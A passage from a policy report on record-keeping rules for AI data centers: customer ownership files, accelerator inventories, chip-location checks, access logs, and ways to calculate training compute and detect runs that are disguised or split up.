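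The 2024 proposal's fields are a good start, but the export rule requires more about owners and use. A file for a large customer needs at least these:

| Field | Why it belongs in the file | When to update it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name, registration number, addresses and headquarters | Identifies the company that signed the contract | At any change |
| All direct and indirect owners, up to the ultimate parent | Shows whether a restricted company is behind the customer | At any change, and yearly |
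| Directors and others with control | Control may not follow share ownership | At any change, and yearly |
| Source of payment | May reveal a funder who is not a declared owner | At each new source |
| Administrators, with login addresses and times | Can link accounts that look unrelated | Continuously |
| Stated use, and anyone for whom the customer trains or runs models | Shows who benefits from the computing | At each new use or client |
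| Accelerators and TPP available to the customer at all linked sites | Shows when access crosses a threshold | At each change in allocation |
| Evidence checked, results and unresolved discrepancies | Lets an inspector judge the operator's decision | At each check |
| Supplier notices and export licenses | Shows which conditions apply to the chips | On receipt |

The ownership field has to cover owners whom banks need not identify. Holland & Knight says banks must identify each person who owns 25 percent or more of a corporate customer, plus one person who manages it. If five Chinese investors each held 20 percent, a bank would need to name only the manager. The export rule's note refers to direct or indirect ownership or control with no such cutoff, so an operator that copied the bank form could miss all five investors.

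A proposed rule for banks offers a better model for deciding when to recheck who owns a customer. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) describes the proposal, under which a bank would recheck owners when it learns of facts that cast doubt on its information, or when its own risk procedures call for it. A data center operator might not hear that a privately held customer has been sold, so the contract should require the customer to report a change of owner within days. The operator should also recheck every large customer once a year.

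If the Singapore company closes its account in June 2029, the 2024 proposal and the bank rules would allow the operator to delete its records at different times:

| Record | 2024 proposal | Bank rules |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and address | June 2031 | June 2034 |
| Notes on the first check, January 2027 | June 2031 | January 2032 |
| Notes on the recheck after the sale, March 2028 | June 2031 | March 2033 |

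In autumn 2032, an investigator would find nothing under the 2024 proposal, and only the name, address and sale notes under the bank rules. The ten-year schedule in the previous section would require keeping everything until June 2039.

The 2024 proposal is also ambiguous about which event starts the retention period. If the customer last logged in during February 2029, an operator counting from last access could delete the records in February 2031, four months earlier.

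### When the file names the wrong customer

A shell company can pass an identity check with genuine documents because its registration is valid, even though the person who directs it appears nowhere in them. Guidance from BIS lists warning signs, including a company with little or no presence online and a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent the seller can't determine. An operator can catch careless fronts with these signs, but a patient buyer can build a website and wait a year, so the operator also needs to compare the declared owners with the source of payment and the people who actually administer the account.

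Someone with stolen identity documents can pass a check that only confirms the documents are real. The operator therefore has to contact the supposed customer through a channel the operator found independently, such as a telephone number in a public register, and ask whether the company opened the account. The operator can afford to visit large customers in person. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, renting 5,000 accelerators for a year costs about $88 million, so the cost of a few flights and a week of a lawyer's time is negligible in comparison.

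A buyer who rents 500 accelerators under each of ten stolen identities is harder to detect. Each account has 8 million TPP, which is below the export threshold, but together they have 80 million. No single file looks unusual, so the operator could find the group only by searching across files for shared payment sources, administrators or login addresses. The operator should therefore keep those fields in a form that software can search.

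When the customer is a reseller, an accurate file may identify only the middleman. Katten warns that an opaque reseller or broker can bring a data center under the export rule, and recommends contracts that prohibit resale to restricted companies and give the operator rights to audit, suspend and terminate. These contracts help only if the operator enforces them. Two resellers in a row would otherwise be enough to hide the user, so a license could require each reseller to keep files to the same standard and to give the operator the identity of any customer above a set size.

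The export rule's presumption of knowledge gives data centers in this chain some reason to get answers from their resellers, since those that can't may lose access to new chips. But that incentive weakens once the chips have arrived, and the presumption doesn't catch a data center that supplies a convincing false file. Under the presumption, an operator is therefore better off inventing users than admitting it doesn't know them. Regulators need to check a sample of files against outside evidence, including by contacting the customers named in them.

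In colocation, the operator provides the building, power and cooling, while the tenant brings its own chips and rents them to users the operator never meets. The operator may have no technical way to identify those users, and the tenant would have good commercial reasons not to name them. WilmerHale reads the export rule as applying to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, which would include the tenant and might include the operator.

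A facility license should require the tenant to identify users, because the tenant controls the accounts, and should give the regulator direct access to the tenant's files. The operator would keep a file on the tenant. It can also record what it sees, such as the number of racks, the power they draw and the equipment passing through the loading dock.

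## Keeping the accelerator inventory and access logs

In November 2026, Bloomberg reporters used serial numbers in Chinese financing documents to find a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data center. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled the rack, traced the numbers to a shipment it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte said it didn't know how the rack had reached Shanghai. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that the rack was a sample unit and Gigabyte had the export permits and a signed promise against resale to restricted destinations.

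The manufacturer knew where the rack started, and the financing documents showed where it ended up. Whoever took delivery would have to provide the record of the months in between.

### From delivery to disposal

Suppose the example facility receives one accelerator in March 2027 and scraps it in 2032. The operator would owe an entry at each of these steps:

| Step | What the operator enters | Who else should have a record |
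|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Date, seller, any export license, and the serial numbers of the chip, its server and its rack | Seller and carrier |
| First start | Public key matching the private key inside the chip | Maker |
| Installation | Hall, rack and slot, and the owner if a tenant brought the chip | Tenant |
| Move | Old and new positions, time, work order and the people who did it | Security staff, from door logs |
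| Repair or return | Fault, date out, carrier, and the serial number of any replacement | Maker |
| Resale | Buyer, buyer's ultimate parent, destination and date | Buyer and carrier |
| Destruction | Date, method, photograph of the serial number and names of witnesses | Recycling company |

The entry needs both a serial number and a key because someone can print a new label in a minute, but copying a private key out of a chip is much harder. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers typically buy chips through a shell company in a third country, relabel them and ship them to China. The operator also has to record which chips are in which server, since a thief could otherwise remove the chips and leave a server with the right number on its case.

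Repairs are the most likely source of honest mistakes. The maker may keep the faulty chip and send back a different one, so the operator has to close the old chip's record and open a new one. Destruction records are easier to abuse, because an operator that wanted to sell 500 accelerators secretly could list them as scrap and the inventory would still look complete. A license could require the operator to keep failed chips in a locked room until the next inspection, which would cost almost nothing.

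The inventory should also cover spare, loaned and test units. An exemption for samples would have left out the rack that turned up in Shanghai.

### Making the count balance

Nuclear inspectors have relied on this kind of bookkeeping since the 1970s. Under agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, operators of nuclear plants record the nuclear material that arrives and leaves, and regularly measure their stock. Opening stock plus receipts minus removals should equal the measured stock. Inspectors call any difference "material unaccounted for."

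A year at the example facility might look like this:

100,000 + 1,200 received − 700 returned to the maker − 450 destroyed = 100,050.

If the operator counts 99,978 accelerators, 72 are missing, the same number as in the Shanghai rack.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium. At a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, some of it sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error, so the measured stock rarely matches the records exactly. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant was about 206 kilograms short of the plutonium it should have extracted since 1977, and attributed the shortfall largely to waste and measurement error. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as enough for a possible bomb. Accelerators come in whole units, so the count should match the records exactly, and the operator can identify each missing chip by its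 serial number.

The nuclear model covers only what the inspected party declares, and an accelerator inventory would have the same weakness. Before 1991, Iraq submitted its declared nuclear material to inspection while running a secret weapons program. A data center operator could keep a perfect inventory of 100,000 accelerators and put another 5,000 in a building that isn't on the license. An inspector would need the sellers' records to discover that the operator had bought 105,000.

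### What sellers have to report

The November export rule gives the US government some of those records. Besides controlling remote access, the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that shipments to companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports under section 743.10.

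These reports are due on the first business day of the following month. National Law Review lists the required fields:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the export classification, product name and seller's product code
- the TPP and quantity
- the transaction date.

The section 743.10 fields don't include serial numbers, although an older Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on high-performance computers required them. From those fields, BIS might learn that a US company received 5,000 accelerators in Malaysia in January, and it could compare that figure with the company's own count. But if 72 chips turned up in Shanghai, the report wouldn't show whether they came from that shipment. Gigabyte evidently already keeps serial numbers by shipment, so adding them to the report should cost sellers little.

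### Malaysia's missing list

Exporters file the monthly reports in Washington, which doesn't help officials in the importing country. On 1 December, when the first reports would have been due, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked the United States for a list of buyers so that customs officers can register the equipment and watch for later shipments abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

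Malaysia has good reason to want the list soon. When BIS reviews licenses, it will consider the quality of a country's export controls. It also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

Johari announced on 12 November that data centers would have to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs) they import. He has since said that the duty to disclose GPUs will cover only those under US export controls, as The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports. The government expects to introduce its data center bill in 2027.

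Malaysia needs serial numbers and a duty to report removals as well as a count of imports, because a count alone would not have detected the Shanghai rack. If an importer declared 72 GPUs in 2025 and shipped them to China in 2026, the declaration would still be correct. Malaysia also needs to cover importers that don't run data centers, since a distributor or shell company may divert the chips.

It is less clear whether Malaysia lacks the power to stop such shipments. The Rakyat Post reports that the government admits it has no specific law against physical re-export. But the digital minister told The Star that the Strategic Trade Act of 2010 already provides controls, and that the trade ministry has added requirements for exporting US-made AI chips. Customs officers would struggle to enforce a law against re-export while they don't know which chips entered the country.

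The allegations against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, also partly concern inventory. In November the US blacklisted Megaspeed and several related companies, including Malaysian subsidiaries, over the risk that they would divert chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Shanghai data center has links to a former Megaspeed executive, but *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* notes that Bloomberg did not establish that the company diverted the rack.

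Malaysian agencies are still investigating Speedmatrix, one of those subsidiaries. With the serial numbers of everything Speedmatrix imported, they could visit its sites and find out in days whether any chips were missing. To find out whether Chinese customers were using the chips remotely, they would need the customer files, which they also lack. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that most operators are bound by confidentiality agreements with their clients. He wants a secure reporting channel that protects commercial information, which seems a reasonable condition for a list showing where thousands of valuable chips are.

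### Why electricity use can't give a chip count

Malaysia's plan would collect electricity figures alongside the chip count, but officials couldn't work out one from the other. Suppose a busy accelerator draws one kilowatt, as before, and an idle one draws 0.3 kilowatts. A reading of 70 megawatts could mean 70,000 busy accelerators. It could equally mean 100,000, of which about 57,000 were busy:

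57,000 × 1 + 43,000 × 0.3 ≈ 70,000 kilowatts.

Newer chips may each draw twice as much power, cooling needs change with the weather, and spares in boxes draw nothing. The 72 missing accelerators would reduce the example facility's 100 megawatts by less than 0.1 percent, too little to notice. In Malaysia, the electricity total and the accelerator count wouldn't cover the same equipment, because the electricity total would include ordinary servers and GPUs that operators don't have to declare.

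A site's electricity use limits how many chips can be running. An operator that claims 100,000 busy accelerators at a site drawing 30 megawatts needs to explain the discrepancy.

### Checking where chips are

Congress may soon require a more direct check through the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, so the act is not yet law.

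What operators must do would depend on the final wording of the Chip Security Act. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July 2025, would have accepted periodic on-site audits or inventories instead of electronic location checks. An August 2025 amendment (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have required location verification within a year of enactment. A good inventory might satisfy the July version, but under the August version the chip itself would need a mechanism for verifying its location.

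The usual proposal for verifying a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Shanghai is about 3,750 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal takes at least 25 milliseconds to make the round trip. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would therefore rule out Shanghai, but not Singapore, which is about 300 kilometers away.

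An operator can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so a quick reply is good evidence and a slow one proves little. The operator would have to explain each chip that doesn't reply, including any that someone has switched off, and an inspector could ask to see it.

Cost doesn't look like a serious objection. Transformer cites IAPS estimates of 100 to 500 new landmark servers worldwide at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Industry groups called the bill's tracking requirements burdensome and wanted a feasibility review first. Eastland notes that Nvidia was among those who said tracking might be technically infeasible. That position is hard to maintain because Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software,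 which can track where processors are for US government audits.

The industry also worries that foreign buyers will distrust tracked chips and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. This worry is harder to dismiss, but it has little bearing on a license for facilities inside the United States. The Act wouldn't cover those facilities, so the license would need its own rule.

### How many accelerators to check

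An inspector doesn't have to find all 100,000 accelerators. If 1 percent are missing, each random check has a 99 percent chance of finding the chip in place, and *n* checks all succeed with probability 0.99ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap, that probability has to fall to 5 percent:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, so 299 checks.

The same formula gives these figures for smaller losses:

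| Missing accelerators | What the number represents | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 percent of the site | About 300 |
| 751 | The export rule's threshold of 12 million TPP | About 400 |
| 100 | 0.1 percent of the site | About 3,000 |
| 72 | One rack like the one in Shanghai | About 4,200 |

One percent is 1,000 accelerators, well over the export rule's threshold, so a license should require at least the 400 checks. At five minutes each, they would take one inspector about 33 hours. Catching the loss of a single rack would take about 350 hours, so that job is better left to the operator's full count and to software that queries every chip.

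The formula only works if the inspector draws individual accelerators at random. Checking all 360 chips in five racks of 72 would be quicker, but if whole racks were missing, this would amount to only five checks. With 1 percent of racks gone, the chance of finding a gap would be about 5 percent instead of 97 percent.

The operator should hand over the inventory, and a hash of it, before learning which serial numbers the inspector has drawn. It should also stop moving equipment until the inspector has finished, so that staff can't carry chips from one hall to the next ahead of the inspection. Sampling from the inventory can't reveal accelerators that were never listed, so the inspector should also pick some rack positions at random and check whether the accelerators there are in the inventory.

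### Access logs

When a count comes up short, the access logs can help the operator find out why. If the operator found every accelerator in a hall on 3 May and was missing 72 on 10 May, the door records would narrow the search to the people who entered the hall that week. The logs should show each person's entry and exit, who escorted visitors, and what equipment left through the loading dock. Because someone can use another person's badge, the operator also needs camera footage or a fingerprint reader at the hall door.

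Administrators can do damage without entering the building, so for each session the log should record the person, the machine they connected from, the approved work order and the commands they ran. It has to cover the management controller, a small separate computer in most servers that lets staff restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. Someone working through the controller may leave no trace in the server's ordinary log.

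The operator should log firmware changes separately because altered firmware, the low-level software stored on a device, could make an accelerator report false readings. Each entry should list the old and new versions with their hashes, the affected chips, and who approved and installed the change. If an accelerator under-reported its use from June onward, an inspector could check whether someone had changed its firmware that month.

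For model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the log should show which account or program read the files and how much data left the storage system. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up one terabyte. Over a 10-gigabit link, a thief could copy it in

8 × 10¹² bits / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds,

or a little over 13 minutes. A daily summary of traffic could easily hide that. In a rented cluster the tenant often controls the storage, so the license should put this duty on the tenant.

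An administrator with full rights over a server can usually delete its log or temporarily switch logging off, and so can an intruder with the administrator's password. Banks learned the danger of letting people control the records of their own work when Barings collapsed in 1995. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, had hidden £827 million in losses while running both the trading desk and the office that recorded its trades.

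Each machine should send its log entries within seconds to a separate system, run by staff who have no rights over the machines it records. The entries should carry consecutive numbers so that a deletion leaves a gap, and each machine should send a short signal every minute so that somebody notices if logging stops. The log system's own administrators could alter the logs, so someone outside the company should hold its checkpoints. Engineers will still need emergency accounts for problems such as a cooling failure. The operator can allow these accounts as long as they can't turn off logging and a second person reviews each session the next day.

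The 30-month retention period suggested earlier for access logs is too short for entries that record the removal of an accelerator. If a missing accelerator turned up abroad in its fourth year, the inventory would show when it left, but the operator would have deleted the record of who took it out. The operator should copy the door, dock and work-order entries for every removal into the accelerator's history and keep them for the same ten years.

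## Recording training jobs and the computing they use

An accurate inventory shows which accelerators an operator had on a given day, but a regulator needs workload records to know what they were doing. Heim and colleagues see four possible roles for companies that supply computing power: securing the machines, keeping records, verifying what customers tell them, and enforcing rules by cutting customers off. Record keeping is the easiest, since the company only has to collect and hold data, while verification means analyzing the data and questioning customers. Under their proposal, regulators could see summary figures on request, but detailed records would stay confidential unless an enforcement case required them.

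An operator that trains its own models has a motive to distort its records, and Heim and colleagues see the same motive when the operator and the developer are close partners. The records should therefore consist, as far as possible, of facts that others can check.

### What each record contains

If the 90-day job at the example facility began on 1 March 2027, its record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
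|---|---|---|
| Customer | Number of the customer file, and the version in force that day | Billing system |
| Run and job numbers | One number for the whole run, another for each restart | Customer; job scheduler |
| Start and end | 1 March to 30 May 2027 | Billing system; job scheduler |
| Accelerators | 60,000 serial numbers, with the time of any swap | Job scheduler, matched to the inventory |
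| Network grouping | Which accelerators could exchange data, how fast, and how much data left the site | Network equipment |
| Accelerator-hours | 129.6 million | Billing system |
| Peak speed | 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers | Chip maker |
| Measured utilization | 40 percent of that peak, and how the operator measured it | Chip telemetry |
| Total operations | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | Calculation |
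| Declared purpose | Training a new model | Customer |
| Earlier jobs | None | Customer; storage logs |

Billing records are the hardest for a customer to falsify. Heim and colleagues report that providers bill for on-demand machines by the second or the hour, and for reserved machines by the day or month. But a bill for a reserved block of 60,000 accelerators only proves that the customer had them, not that it used them.

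A job scheduler is a program that assigns work to machines. Slurm, a common scheduler, can log who submitted a job, when it ran and on which machines. Large customers often run their own scheduler on the machines they rent, so the operator sees only a single reservation, for 90 days for example, and not the jobs within it. A license should therefore require these customers to send their scheduler's log to the operator while the job runs.

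The run number matters because long training jobs crash and have to be restarted. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 accelerators, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A scheduler may log each restart as a new job, so without a shared run number, one large training run would look to an inspector like hundreds of small jobs.

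Chip telemetry consists of readings from accelerators, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. According to Heim and colleagues, providers generally collect power and network data for whole clusters, but only some collect chip telemetry. Providers don't normally see customers' code or data, so they have to ask what a job is for and which model it started from.

### Calculating the total

The total comes from four factors:

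operations = accelerators × seconds × peak speed × utilization.

For the example job, multiplying the first three figures gives 60,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations. This is a ceiling that the job could reach only if every chip ran at its peak throughout. Multiplying it by 0.4 gives the 1.9 × 10²⁶ calculated earlier. Calculating the ceiling requires only billing data and the chip's specifications. Heim and colleagues would use it to identify the few customers who could train a frontier model.

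Utilization is the least certain factor. The table below shows how recording the wrong utilization changes the total, for the full job and for one that stops after 50 days. True utilization is 40 percent in both cases.

| Recorded utilization | 90-day job | 50-day job |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 1.87 × 10²⁶ | 1.04 × 10²⁶ |
| 38 percent | 1.77 × 10²⁶ | 9.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 30 percent | 1.40 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |
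| 21 percent | 9.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 × 10²⁵ |

If the recorded figure is two percentage points too low, the 50-day job falls below 10²⁶, but the 90-day job does so only if the recorded figure is about half the true one.

An error that large is quite possible because "utilization" has several meanings. Nvidia's standard utilization counter measures the share of time a chip was running any program, so it can read 100 percent when the chip is doing 40 percent of its peak arithmetic. An operator who used that reading would report 4.7 × 10²⁶.

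Confusing number formats can cause the opposite mistake, an undercount. Many accelerators work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the job used 8-bit numbers and reached 20 percent of the 8-bit peak, the total would still be 1.9 × 10²⁶. But a clerk who multiplied that 20 percent by the 16-bit peak would record 9.3 × 10²⁵.

A rule also has to specify whether repeated work counts. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and compute them again later. When they do this throughout, about a quarter of the chips' operations are repeats. Leaving out the repeats would reduce the 50-day job from 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations to 7.8 × 10²⁵, so whether it crossed the threshold would depend entirely on the definition.

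The operator should record the factors used to calculate a training job's total computation, as well as the total itself. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer needs about 60,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization to reach 10²⁶ operations. At the H100's 16-bit peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, those inputs give 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, a discrepancy readers can catch only because the paper gives the inputs.

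A developer can calculate the total another way. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, use the common estimate of six operations per model weight for each token, or fragment of text, in training. A model with a trillion weights trained on 31 trillion tokens would need

6 × 10¹² × 3.1 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations.

A regulator could compare this with the operator's figure. Developers treat these numbers as trade secrets, so they should send them to the regulator, not the operator.

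### Telling training from inference

Training and inference use chips differently. In inference, data passes forward through the model to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight and takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. A large training job also keeps thousands of accelerators steadily busy and exchanging data with one another, with little internet traffic. The load from inference usually rises and falls with user demand.

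Software can learn to recognize these patterns. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95 percent accuracy on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They warn that researchers in this field mostly ran the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when the result is a report to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested much harder cases. They recorded nine standard counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work as training. They then disguised training runs and retrained the classifier over five rounds. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread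 over several chips, even with disguises it hadn't been trained on. Its lowest detection rate was about 43 percent, against an evader who had studied an earlier version of the classifier and mixed light fine-tuning into inference.

These are good results, but the largest machines in the tests had eight accelerators, far fewer than the example facility's 60,000. A 3 percent error rate would also produce many false alarms at a large site. If 40,000 of the facility's accelerators were running inference, the classifier might wrongly flag about 1,200 at any moment. A regulator should therefore look for flags that persist for days across a connected group of accelerators.

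The counters are also only as trustworthy as whoever reads them. A tenant renting machines may be unable to change the operator's readings, but an operator that trains its own models controls the software that reports them and could replay readings from an innocuous job. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores measurements of timing and memory delays for cases where neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted.

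Another option is to measure power draw from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. Their classifier used 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy on models it hadn't seen. The weight update during training helped the classifier most, because the chip mainly moves data in that step and its power draw changes noticeably.

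Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways to disguise training, testing the classifier on each after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of recordings for three of the methods. For the fourth, light fine-tuning mixed with inference, it caught 48 to 88 percent, and at least 98 percent once they added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during the update. Disguise slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, depending on the method and model. With the same slowdowns, the 90-day job would take 125 to 293 days. But they used a single chip and models of at most 21 billion weights, so the slowdown at frontier scale is a guess.

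The two methods need very different amounts of storage. Nine two-byte counters would expand the 16-byte reading assumed earlier to 26 bytes, and a year of readings from 50 to 82 terabytes. Probes on every accelerator would produce about two terabytes a second at two bytes a reading. Gargiulo and Kulp found that keeping one reading in 256 barely affected accuracy. At that rate, taking one random five-second sample per accelerator each day would produce 39 gigabytes a day for the whole site.

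Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power readings alone would catch a government determined to cheat. They prefer to limit the network connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links and an external link fast enough to send answers to users but too slow to train efficiently with other groups. If the operator records such limits and an inspector can check the cables, the record's network field may be better evidence than any classifier.

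### One run in several pieces

A developer could stay below a threshold by splitting a training run across several jobs, accounts or providers. Seferis and Fist compare this to splitting bank deposits and propose a check that uses fields already in the workload record. Software first selects jobs that might be training, based on their total operations, their speed and the bandwidth between machines. It then adds up a customer's jobs that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined total or the combined speed is too high, someone investigates.

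The speed test is useful because it doesn't depend on where one job ends and the next begins. Seferis and Fist would set the limit low enough that training a frontier model without exceeding it would take at least three or four years. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in three years requires about 10¹⁸ operations per second, or roughly 2,600 accelerators at the example facility. A customer that used 2,700 accelerators for 60 days at a time would do only 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations in each job, but the test would still flag it.

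Seferis and Fist argue for this but have not tested it experimentally. They acknowledge that the check could fail if developers learn to train in separate pieces that exchange almost no data, and the latest studies they cite on this are from 2024. Rahman (2026) reports in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that training across separate sites has advanced since then. Regulators shouldn't assume that two jobs are unrelated just because little traffic passed between them.

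Spreading a training run over more chips may not help a developer hide it. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proves that if chips save snapshots of their work at a fixed rate, using more chips for less time can't lower the chance that a random inspection finds a snapshot from the run.

The check depends on good customer files, since ten shell companies with the same owner would otherwise count as ten customers. It also needs a regulator who can add up records from different operators. If a developer does 4 × 10²⁵ operations at each of three operators' sites, no operator sees a job above 10²⁶, although the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. To add up the three records, the regulator would need all three operators to use the same customer number for the developer. Hashes of the model at the start and end of each job could link an honest customer's records, because the hash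 at the end of one job would match the hash at the start of the next. A customer who wanted to hide the link could break the match by changing a single weight between jobs.

Seferis and Fist suggest examining jobs of 10²⁴ operations or more when the legal limit is 10²⁶. A license could require a full record of each job above that lower threshold, which the example job would pass in under 12 hours. For smaller jobs, a daily total of accelerator-hours for each customer should be enough to reveal when a customer runs a large number of them.

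### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, so the record of a fine-tuning job has to identify the model it started from. Reviewers can then add the computing used in both runs. For example, a fine-tuning job of 2 × 10²⁵ operations on a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ to train brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶.

Reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Producing the answers is inference, and it often happens on separate accelerators from the weight updates. A classifier that examined each chip alone would label much of the run as inference.

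Suppose a developer uses 20,000 accelerators at the example facility for 30 days of reinforcement learning on that model, which has already taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The new job uses about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If 70 percent of them generate answers, the weight updates use only about 6 × 10²⁴. The model's total is then 1.11 × 10²⁶ operations if the whole job counts, or 9.6 × 10²⁵ if only the weight updates do.

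The computing used to generate answers and the computing used to train on them should both count toward a model's training total, because the model couldn't have learned without the answers. The EU AI Act's recitals similarly include synthetic data generation in that total. The operator should assign one run number to all the accelerators involved and record generation and training separately, so that a regulator with a different counting rule can recalculate the total.

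### When the operator can't see the jobs

A colocation tenant runs its own scheduler, so the license should require the tenant to keep the workload record as well as the files on its users. The operator can supply independent readings of each rack's power and of the traffic into and out of the tenant's area.

Those readings give only a rough range for the computing used. If a tenant draws 30 megawatts for 90 days at one kilowatt per busy accelerator, it is running about 30,000 accelerators. At 40 percent utilization they would do 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 45 percent 1.05 × 10²⁶. Heim and colleagues note that power use doesn't rise in proportion to computing, so the operator can't infer utilization from the meter.

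A probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's might at least identify the type of work without relying on the tenant's software. They attached theirs to the power supply of a single chip, and doing the same in colocation would mean opening the tenant's servers. It is not yet known whether a probe on the power supply to a whole rack could separate the overlapping signals of 72 chips. The tenant would have to agree to the equipment as a condition of the lease.

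### The reporting rule proposed in 2024

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring US companies to report each quarter any plans for the next six months to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would also have had to report computing clusters with both a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second and internal network links faster than 300 gigabits a second. With fast enough links, one more accelerator would have brought the example facility under the rule. Commerce could then have asked about security and the results of safety tests.

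The proposal implemented part of Executive Order 14110, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule since the order was revoked. Under the rule, the government would have received companies' own plans but no operator records to check them against. The cluster test is still a useful precedent because it treats the links between machines as part of what makes a site capable of large-scale training.

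### Recording for a threshold that will change

A computing threshold is convenient because a developer can calculate the total before anyone has tested the model. But the relationship between computing and ability changes over time. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2027 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2030. Ansari also puts the doubling time for the computing used in frontier training at about six months. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more of the largest runs while missing new models as capable as those it once covered.

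Legislators have set different compute thresholds. Rahman notes that the EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) argues that a threshold shouldn't be an end in itself and needs a way to be updated. The EU AI Act allows updates, but Ansari points out that it contains no formula for them.

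If an operator recorded only whether each job exceeded 10²⁶ operations, its records would be of little use to a regulator after the threshold changed. Recording each job's accelerators, hours, peak speed, utilization and links to earlier jobs would let a regulator that adopted a 10²⁵ threshold in 2030 apply it to every job since 2027. The 10²⁴ threshold for keeping full records would need to fall too. If methods keep improving threefold each year, then in a little over four years 10²⁴ operations will achieve what 10²⁶ achieve now. That is less than half of the ten years for which the operator would keep each record.

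## Choosing between keeping inference requests and keeping only usage metadata

Accelerator counts and hours describe a training job fairly well, but they are much less informative about inference, because a model can summarize a contract and write code for breaking into a hospital's network on the same chips in the same minute. The schedule proposed earlier would keep usage metadata (the account, time, model and volume of each request) for 12 months. It left open whether anyone should keep content, meaning the prompts and outputs.

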